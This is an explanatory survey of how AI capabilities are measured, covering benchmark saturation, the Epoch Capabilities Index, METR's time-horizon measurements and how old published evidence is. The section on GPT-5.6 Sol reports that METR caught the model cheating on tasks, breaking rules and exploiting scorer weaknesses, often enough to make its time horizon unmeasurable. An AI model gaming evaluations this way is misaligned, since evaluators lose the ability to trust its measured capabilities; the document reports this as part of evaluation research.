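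The agents failed this test, so the doubts about elicitation apply. The team addressed them in part by repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. The sample was also tiny, with only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. There was no human comparison either. The original research on these questions took months, and a paper by a capable graduate student with six days might have been rejected too. The result supports the claim that these agents, in mid-2026, did not produce publishable answers to these two questions in a week, but it is only weak evidence about AI research in general.

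Earlier projects had submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, and a few were accepted. The AI Scientist-v2 project submitted three papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers disagree so much that an acceptance is weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

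| How the work is graded | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, against a fixed target | The system can improve a known measure, and others can repeat the test cheaply | Whether it can choose a promising question or recognise a dead end |
| Blind peer review | The paper persuaded a few reviewers | How many attempts failed, and whether other reviewers would agree |
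| By experts who have studied the same unpublished question | The work stands up to close reading, with little chance of a leak | How often the system would succeed on other questions |

The agents did much better at the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People had to step in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request to make the writing clearer. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of the study's collaborators for predictions. Of the eleven who answered the question about failures, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Anyone relying on the coding benchmarks, even with their broken tasks, would have predicted this better.

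## How benchmarks expire and what replaces them

Even a benchmark that measures the right ability loses most of its value once the best systems all score about the same on it. Buyers can't use it to choose between those systems, and researchers can't use it to tell whether the next system is better.

The usual name for this is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the maximum, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, five systems might all score about 60% because they share a weakness or because the test is too small to separate them. A new kind of model could still score well above them, which a saturated benchmark leaves no room for.

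A plateau in benchmark scores is easy to misread. A developer may present it as a sign that the task is solved, and a critic may present it as a limit on what models can do.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number. Let $s_1$ and $s_5$ be the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark, written as fractions, and let $m$ be the number of questions that enter the calculation. They divide the gap between the two scores by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce:

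$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$S$ is the saturation index. If chance could easily explain the gap, $R$ is small and $S$ is close to 1. If the gap is much bigger than chance would produce, $S$ is close to 0. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

For $m$, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself, because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated just because of their size.

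The same scores can indicate high or low saturation, depending on $m$. Suppose the best system scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 92%. With $m = 20$, the standard error is about 7.8 percentage points, so $R \approx 0.39$ and saturation is high ($S \approx 0.86$). With $m = 400$, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so $R \approx 1.72$ and saturation is low ($S \approx 0.05$).

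Neither the full question count nor its square root works well for every benchmark. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the five best systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the study gives an index of 0.92. Counting all 500 questions would lower the index to about 0.14, making a nearly saturated test look unsaturated. The square root causes the opposite error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The five best scores span 11.4 points, but $R$ is only 1.23 because the formula treats the test as if it had 50 questions. The usual 95% standard requires an $R$ of about 1.96, so the first and fifth systems would count as indistinguishable. With all 2,500 questions, $R$ is nearly 9.

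The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading system is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although the leading systems score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues say this looks more like stagnation, but they still put the benchmark in the "very high saturation" group.

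### The survey of 60 benchmarks

The study applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. It rated 29 of them as at least highly saturated, including 14 as very highly saturated.

Benchmark age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors when the study considered many properties together. Older tests tended to be more saturated and bigger tests less so. The other properties mattered less than many people expect:

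- Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests.
- English-only tests looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average.
- Tests written by experts seemed to last longer, though age again makes the comparison uncertain.
- Tests with hidden answers did no better than public ones.

The finding about hidden answers is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if a hidden test saturates as fast as a public one, its scores before then can be more trustworthy, because models are less likely to have seen the answers.

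The age effect is modest on its own. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The effect of test size is partly built into the index's formula, because a bigger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same scores.

Changing the settings reorders the benchmarks only slightly, but it moves many of them between the study's five saturation bands, from very low to very high. Only 48% stayed in the same band when the study compared the top three systems instead of the top five, and 18% did when it used the full number of questions. The claim that MATH-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam is therefore much more solid than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

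The survey is also becoming outdated. It lists the ARC-AGI puzzles among the tests that had not been saturated despite long exposure, but by November 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 95.8%.

### How long benchmarks last

The table gives an early and a later score for five well-known tests. The first two rows come from Akhtar and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
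|---|---|---|---|
| MATH / MATH-500 | 6.9% (GPT-2, March 2021) | 99.2% (o3, 2025) | About four years |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 87.7% (Grok 4, July 2025) | 20 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | 48.4% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 13 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 14 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months |

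The table covers famous tests, not a random sample, so it can't show that benchmarks in general are expiring faster. But it does show that models can go from solving almost none of a very hard test to solving almost all of it in little more than a year. In February 2026, the top scores on Humanity's Last Exam were still well below the maximum.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the most striking case because its makers expected its research-level mathematics problems to resist AI for a long time. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so some of the early failures may have been due to errors in the problems. But errors in a few dozen problems could not explain a rise of more than 90 points.

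Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, often has to replace expired benchmarks because its Intelligence Index averages the results of several. In January 2026 it dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from the index and added harder tests. The top score fell from 73 to about 50, although no model had become worse. By September the index had reached version 4.3, on which the leading models scored 53. Anyone who compared that score with the previous year's 73 without checking the version would wrongly conclude that AI models had become less capable.

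### What an expired test still shows

A score at the ceiling gives only a lower limit on what a system can do. If a model answers all 100 questions on a test correctly, and they are a fair sample of questions of that kind, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on such questions is above 97%. That evidence stays just as strong after people stop using the benchmark. But it doesn't show how well the model would do on harder questions, so two models with perfect scores could still differ greatly in ability.

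Saturation can mean that systems have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that this is good news if the test was valid. It is a problem only when people keep using the test to rank systems or look for remaining weaknesses.

Errors in a test can also lower its ceiling below 100%, as they probably did with SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI retired it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, discussed below, used only 575 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam that a separate project had verified.

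A benchmark expires only for the systems that have reached its ceiling. ARC-AGI-2 no longer separates the leading systems from one another, but it still separated them from the Nvidia model that scored 1.9% in October 2026. Someone choosing a small, cheap model may learn more from an old test than from a new one on which every small model scores zero.

Replacing an expired test with a harder one changes what is measured, which is how GPT-5.6 Sol could do so well on ARC-AGI-2 and so badly on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. Neither score shows how much better Sol is than the models of 2024. To measure that, researchers need a common scale that links each test to the next.

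### Joining benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that gives each model one number based on its scores across many benchmarks of different difficulty. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who sat different exams.

Each model $i$ has an ability $C_i$. Each benchmark $j$ has a difficulty $D_j$ and a slope $\alpha_j$, which says how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

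$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j (C_i - D_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that together best fit all the known scores.

Scores from models that have taken more than one benchmark make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and model X scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. By the formula, X's ability is 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 2 units below the new test's, so the new test is 4 units harder. An early model that scored 50% on the old test is then 4 units behind a recent model that scores 50% on the new one, even if the two models have never taken the same test.

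That comparison depends on X. Suppose leaked answers had raised X's score on the old test from 73% to 88%. X's real position would then be only 1 unit above the old test's difficulty, the new test would be 3 units harder than the old one, and the calculation would have exaggerated the progress between the early and recent models by a third. Epoch AI fits many models and benchmarks at once, so a single bad score distorts its results less. But if leaks or careful tuning raised most models' scores on older tests, adding more models would not remove the error.

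The method makes some other assumptions:

- One number is enough to describe a model. Desai and colleagues found that capability tests rank models in similar ways, which gives this some support. But a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at coding gets a middling score that describes neither ability.
- A benchmark's difficulty stays the same. A new harness can make a test easier for every later model, and the index would count that as higher ability.
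- The known scores are comparable, although developers choose different settings and often publish only the results they like.
- Some benchmarks are still hard enough for the best models.

The last of these matters most for expiry. With a slope of 1, a model 4 units above a test's difficulty scores 98.2%, and one 5 units above it scores 99.3%. The extra unit of ability adds only about one correct answer in a hundred, a difference that noise can easily hide. The ECI can remain useful after any one benchmark expires, but only if people keep making new benchmarks.

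The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placed every other model relative to these two. A gain of 20 points is therefore about as large as the step from a leading model of mid-2024 to one of August 2025. The 20-point gap doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, and a score doesn't show which tasks a model can do.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates how well AI systems work on their own, uses a scale with a more concrete unit, the time a human expert takes to complete a task. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this number for leading models on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks.

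METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which describes how success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $b$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

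The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%, or $h/4^{1/b}$. If $b$ is 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Its 99% horizon would be less than a minute and a half. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so METR compares them to work for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. A system with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

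A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Knowing which of these groups a task belonged to would be far more useful to a user than knowing the average.

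Gary Marcus has objected to the 50% threshold because hardly anyone would accept a tool that fails half the time. He is right that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to when people can rely on a system. In the example above, the five-hour horizon drops to one hour for someone who needs 80% reliability. But METR chose 50% as a measuring point, not as a standard for good work. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice of threshold affects the estimated task length far more than its growth rate. METR expects the same trend at higher reliability but has not measured it.

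*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes how METR calculates its 80% figures. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a reliable success rate has to allow for the hard ones. A statistician who does some work with METR commented that the post's approach to this was correct. According to another comment, one data point per task provides little information, so the results depend heavily on what the analyst assumes beforehand.

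### The 2026 revisions

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the measurement. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 tasks and moved the tests to different software.

The estimates for the same models changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, a gain of 55%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. The horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Nearly all of these changes were within METR's published margins of error, but those margins are wide. The new range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

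Because older models moved down and newer ones moved up, the growth rate changed as well. METR gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks | Yearly growth at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row mixes old and new data, because METR did not retest the earliest models. The choice of starting year matters more than the choice of tasks. "The time horizon doubles every seven months" and "it doubles every three months" are both accurate reports of METR's January figures. Anyone who quotes only one should say which years it covers.

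A second correction followed on 3 March. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the curve fitting had a mistake in its regularization, a technique that discourages extreme values. Fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier language models less. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut is about a month of progress. That hardly matters over several years, but it can matter a great deal when people argue about whether the latest model is ahead of the trend.

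One of the method's main authors had already warned about such arguments in a January note published by METR (2026). The note stood by the core results but said that many people overstate the measurements' precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

### Too few long tasks

METR's main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on LessWrong, noted that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. It added that METR had published the topic of each task, so a developer could train on similar work, perhaps without intending to influence the result.

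Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. A strong model's horizon therefore depends partly on estimates of how long a person would need.

Another post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that the measurement is too noisy to separate models that plainly differ. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, whose margins of error overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. The complaint about noise is fair, but overlapping margins don't prove that METR's data can't be used to distinguish two models. Both models did many of the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection would push both estimates in the same direction, and comparing the models task by task would be more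 precise.

Adding tasks solved the problem only briefly. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but METR can't measure 40-hour horizons without plenty of tasks around that length, and a task that takes an expert a week is expensive to write and to time.

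By mid-August METR had added no more models to the chart, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without an estimate. As of early October it did not seem to have published an estimate for GPT-6 Astra either. METR says it has limited capacity and that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models, so a gap on the chart should not count as evidence that progress has slowed.

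### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026, but the result depended on how METR treated cheating, which means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole, such as a weakness in the scoring. METR (2026) reports that it caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent harness.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the results for two ways of counting, and R&D World adds the third:

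| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its normal rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (margin of error: 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 89 days, that difference equals more than a year of progress, and it depends entirely on the choice of scoring rule. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

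Counting cheating as failure measures how often Sol finished the task as set, which is what an employer wants to know. It may understate what Sol could do within the rules, because a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. If cheating counts as success, the score instead measures a different ability, how often Sol could satisfy the scorer.

Excluding the attempts comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's advice to discard outputs that were not real attempts at the task, but here it removed the data from several of the longest tasks, which were among the most informative. The 71-hour estimate is nearly useless because its margin of error extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

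The 11.3-hour figure is the most defensible of the three, if readers take it as a measure of how Sol performed under the rules and not as the limit of its ability. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because METR had received sensitive information. The published finding is unflattering to OpenAI, which is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't know what the review changed.

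### Reading the transcripts of solved tasks

Harder tests and longer tasks both take time to build. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tries to get more information from old tests. Two models may both solve a problem, one with a clean argument and the other after a lot of floundering. They get the same score, but their transcripts, the full records of what each model wrote and did, might show which one is stronger.

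The study tested this on past models, whose abilities it could measure separately:

1. It grouped models by the half-year in which they came out. Models from one half-year served as references, and the task was to predict the ability of models from the next.
2. It treated a question as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly.
3. It used the remaining, harder questions to measure each model's actual ability, with item response theory.
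4. It tried to predict that ability from transcripts of saturated questions that the model had answered correctly, so that right and wrong answers gave nothing away.

The best method was pairwise judging. A language model judges which of two correct transcripts for the same question came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, because judges may favour whichever transcript comes first. The study then converts these judgments into an ability estimate, using comparisons between reference models to measure how reliably the judge picks the stronger one.

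Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26. The baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the reference models, had an error 5.3 times as large (1.37). Judging transcripts one at a time had an error of 1.01, and a method based on simple features such as length and the number of hedging words had an error of 0.86.

The 5.3 figure is the most favourable presentation of the result. In a second analysis in the appendix, which allows for differences between subjects and between models, pairwise judging reduced the error to an estimated 0.42 of the baseline's, with a plausible range from 0.20 to 0.93. That is about a 2.4-fold improvement, though the true improvement might be quite small. The gain was clear in coding and cybersecurity but not statistically significant in mathematics or science.

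The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than the last batch. In coding, the average ability of the models in the study rose by about one unit between late 2025 and early 2026, so this assumption was bound to produce large errors. A baseline that extended the recent trend would have been a harder and fairer comparison.

The method did worst when models changed most. In early 2025 the first reasoning models entered the data, and judges from the previous half-year underestimated these models' mathematical ability by 2 to 3 units. The squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others. Hiding the reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the error. A safety evaluator relying on the method at that time would have missed the kind of jump in ability that they most need to notice. Pairwise judging failed to beat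 the baseline in four of the ten test periods in mathematics and science.

Limited access to transcripts is another obstacle. Hiding the models' reasoning made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually don't release the full reasoning of their best models. The study tested six of these closed models on coding tasks without their full reasoning, and pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one subject and a few models.

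It is also unclear which features of an answer the judge rewards. In one example from the study, two models correctly answer a physics question. The judge prefers the longer answer regardless of the order in which the two are presented, and praises its rigour, but misses its false claim that the squares of 1 and −1 add up to 1. If judges reward the look of a careful derivation, a developer could raise its models' estimated ability by training them to write longer explanations, and transcripts would then become less reliable as evidence, much as scores do.

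## How old the evidence is when it is read

By the time people read a test result, companies may have replaced the systems it describes. How much this matters depends on how long the delay is and what the reader wants to conclude.

### From release to citation

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Its dates show the stages that most published results go through:

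| Stage | In the biology trial | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the models | Mostly the first half of 2025 | The version on sale may differ from the one outsiders saw in advance |
| Test | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | Companies release new models or alter old ones while the study is running |
| Write-up | August 2025 to February 2026 | Stronger models come out, and authors may leave out versions, dates and settings |
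| Publication | 18 February 2026 | The abstract may turn "these models" into "AI" |
| Citation | Any time since | Readers may drop the date and restate the finding in the present tense |

The trial was published only 180 days after its last session, and its title says which models it covers. But anyone who cited it in October 2026 as evidence about what AI does for beginners was describing systems more than a year old.

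### Model age and claim currency

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes model age from claim currency. Model age is the time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's appearance. Claim currency is how well supported a conclusion remains after the systems it describes have changed.

A study has one model age, but some of its conclusions can be more out of date than others. A 500-day-old study may still be the best evidence about a tool that a hospital uses every day, while a 20-day-old benchmark result can mislead if the paper describes it as a result about "AI" and leaves out the harness.

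Model age can also make a study look more current than it is. The newest model in the biology trial was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, which gives a model age of 195 days. But the participants could use GPT-5 in only the last 12 of the 39 sessions, so most of the work relied on older models.

Iacono calculated the model age of 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median was 281 days, or about nine months, and the range was 11 to 939 days. The 25 journal articles had a median of 395 days, and the 14 preprints (papers posted before peer review) had a median of 56 days. But even in three preprints that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest model tested was between 455 and 722 days old.

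In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a public successor when the study appeared. Only seven studies identified the exact version of a model they tested, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

These figures describe a hand-picked sample. Iacono chose the studies to cover many tasks and kinds of publication, found candidates with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and coded them without a second reader. The whole paper took two days. All 40 studies tested an OpenAI system, which may be due as much to the search as to the field. The coding is public, so anyone can check it, but a sample chosen this way can't show how old the evidence in AI research is in general.

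A much larger sample exists for medicine. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, and could calculate a model age for 5,775 of them. The average age rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint tested one released 3 months earlier.

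Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the age of the models tested in randomised trials to the choice of model, not to the time that trials take. They found that 62% of randomised trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updates, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, the models in trials were no older than those in other studies.

Slow research may explain more of the gap than Bin Tareaf and colleagues allow. If a trial starts with a current model but takes so long that the developer discontinues the model before publication, the trial would count as one that chose a discontinued model. The analysis also appears to date a family still in development by its latest release, which would give a slow trial and a quick preprint on such a family about the same age. Only 22 trials named a family still in development.

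### *Frontier Lag*

Days are a crude measure, because a cheap model released last week may be much weaker than a flagship from last year. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) instead measures the gap in capability. For each paper, it takes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing and subtracts the score of the best model tested.

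Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models, and found 112,303 records. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, screened the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that evaluate a named model on a task in an applied field such as medicine, law or coding. They could calculate a gap for 12,668 of these papers.

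The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The middle half of the papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points, and about one paper in six tested the best model available. Among the 746 papers that state when they ran their tests and have a usable score, the median was 3.52 points.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, a gap of 10.45 points is about 8 to 9 months of progress, and a gap of 3.52 points is about 3 months. Gringras and Salahshoor put the average rise between March 2023 and April 2026 at about 12.5 points a year, which would make the larger gap about 10 months.

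The gap also grows by 4.07 points with each year of publication, which adds a little over three months of lag at Epoch AI's rate. Researchers move to newer models, but more slowly than companies release them.

Part of the gap arises because some authors choose a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available, which is unrelated to delay. The audit found 4,014 such papers, with a median difference of 12.63 points. However, 2,588 of them involve the same two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and correcting GPT-4's release date by one day would lower the median to 8.54. The difference was also certain to be positive, because the audit counted only papers for which a stronger model in the same family existed.

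### Why the two medians differ so much

Most papers don't say when they ran their tests. Of the papers whose full text the audit could read, only 18.4% did. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The 10.45 figure therefore depends on a guessed date for about 94% of the papers. They also tried other assumptions and looked at parts of the sample separately:

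| Papers or assumption | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Main analysis: tests 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| Tests on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Tests 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| "ChatGPT" read as the best OpenAI model it then offered | 2.21 |
| All papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version left out | 7.49 |
| Published in 2024 | 2.21 |
| Published in 2025 or later | 14.01 |
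| Preprints | 2.91 |
| Journal articles | 12.63 |
| Papers that state their test date | 3.52 |

The assumed test date matters because the best available models keep improving. If a paper's tests took place earlier than the audit assumes, the models available at the time were less powerful, and the audit overstates the gap. If we assume that tests took place a year before publication, the median gap is close to the 3.52 for papers that give a date.

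Vague model names can also distort the gap. 1,897 papers name their main model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The full text identifies the model in 189 of these papers. The audit's assumption made the gap too large in 119 of them and gave the right gap in the other 70. Correcting these 189 papers does not change the overall median of 10.45, but they are only a tenth of the papers with this problem.

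The papers that state a date also differ from the rest. The audit could look for dates only in papers with freely available full text, which come from 2023 and 2024 more often than the others do, and the gap was unusually small in 2024. Authors who record when they ran their tests may also choose models more carefully, though nobody has checked this.

The audit does not separate these causes, so the typical gap at the time of testing could be anywhere from about three months to most of a year. The gap is larger for readers. The row that assumes tests on the day of publication roughly measures how far the median paper trails the frontier when it comes out, which is 14.84 points, or about a year of progress.

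The audit also did not follow its plan, which required stopping to fix the procedure if two human coders did not agree closely on which model a paper mainly tested. The coders fell short of the required agreement, but the work continued. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose this and show that other ways of choosing the main model give medians between 10.45 and 14.01, so the guessed dates are probably the bigger problem.

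### Abstracts that speak of "AI"

An old result does little harm if readers can see which models it covers. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (margin of error 47% to 58%) draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general, although the papers tested particular models. The odds that an abstract does this rose by about 23% a year, before any correction for mistakes made by the AI that read the abstracts.

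Model settings are even harder to find. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts report whether it was on. The ECI uses each model's best result on a benchmark across settings, so a study that ran a model with reasoning off tested a weaker system than the model's score suggests. For such a study, the true distance from the frontier was larger than the audit's figure.

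Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions had. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a range from −0.79 to +0.20, so the audit does not support the suspicion that sceptics test weaker models.

The same lag still does more damage to a negative conclusion, since a newer model may already have succeeded where the old one failed.

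### The biology trial in late 2026

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had hardly any laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had internet access but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

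The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

AI may have helped even in 2025. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In Mayo's terms, this made it a poor test of the claim that AI doubles a beginner's odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

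Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it still suggests that a very large benefit was unlikely.

The trial supports the claim that, in the summer of 2025, access to the leading models probably did not make beginners several times more likely to succeed at such tasks within eight weeks. It provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models, or what AI could do with additional tools. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, so whether newer models help beginners more remains an open question.

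Some of the other findings should last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. The internet group's 6.6% is a useful baseline for future trials even as the models change. But participants struggled with the DNA task partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and a better model might fix that.

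### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Evidence can also go out of date within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network is small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to it.

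In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In mid-May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. Shah (2026) notes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that only a month had passed since the model's launch.

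A result of 3 successes in 10 attempts is not very different from 6 in 10. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 2 successes in 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), to 3 in 10 in AISI's later report, which is little evidence of a real change. The case that the newer Mythos checkpoint was stronger rests on the second simulation and on other tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* calls the newer checkpoint much stronger than the early one.

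Two checkpoints shared the name Mythos Preview, which caused confusion. Epoch AI points out that some benchmark results came from the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. People who said that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5 were right about that version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic gave its partners the newer checkpoint. A security team that relied on the April result in June would have underestimated the version in use.

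Outside evaluators who test models before release regularly face this problem, and they often have little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week for safety checks on an upcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR said that it had tested OpenAI's o3 before its release that month with simple harnesses and in a relatively short time, and that more elicitation would probably raise the scores.

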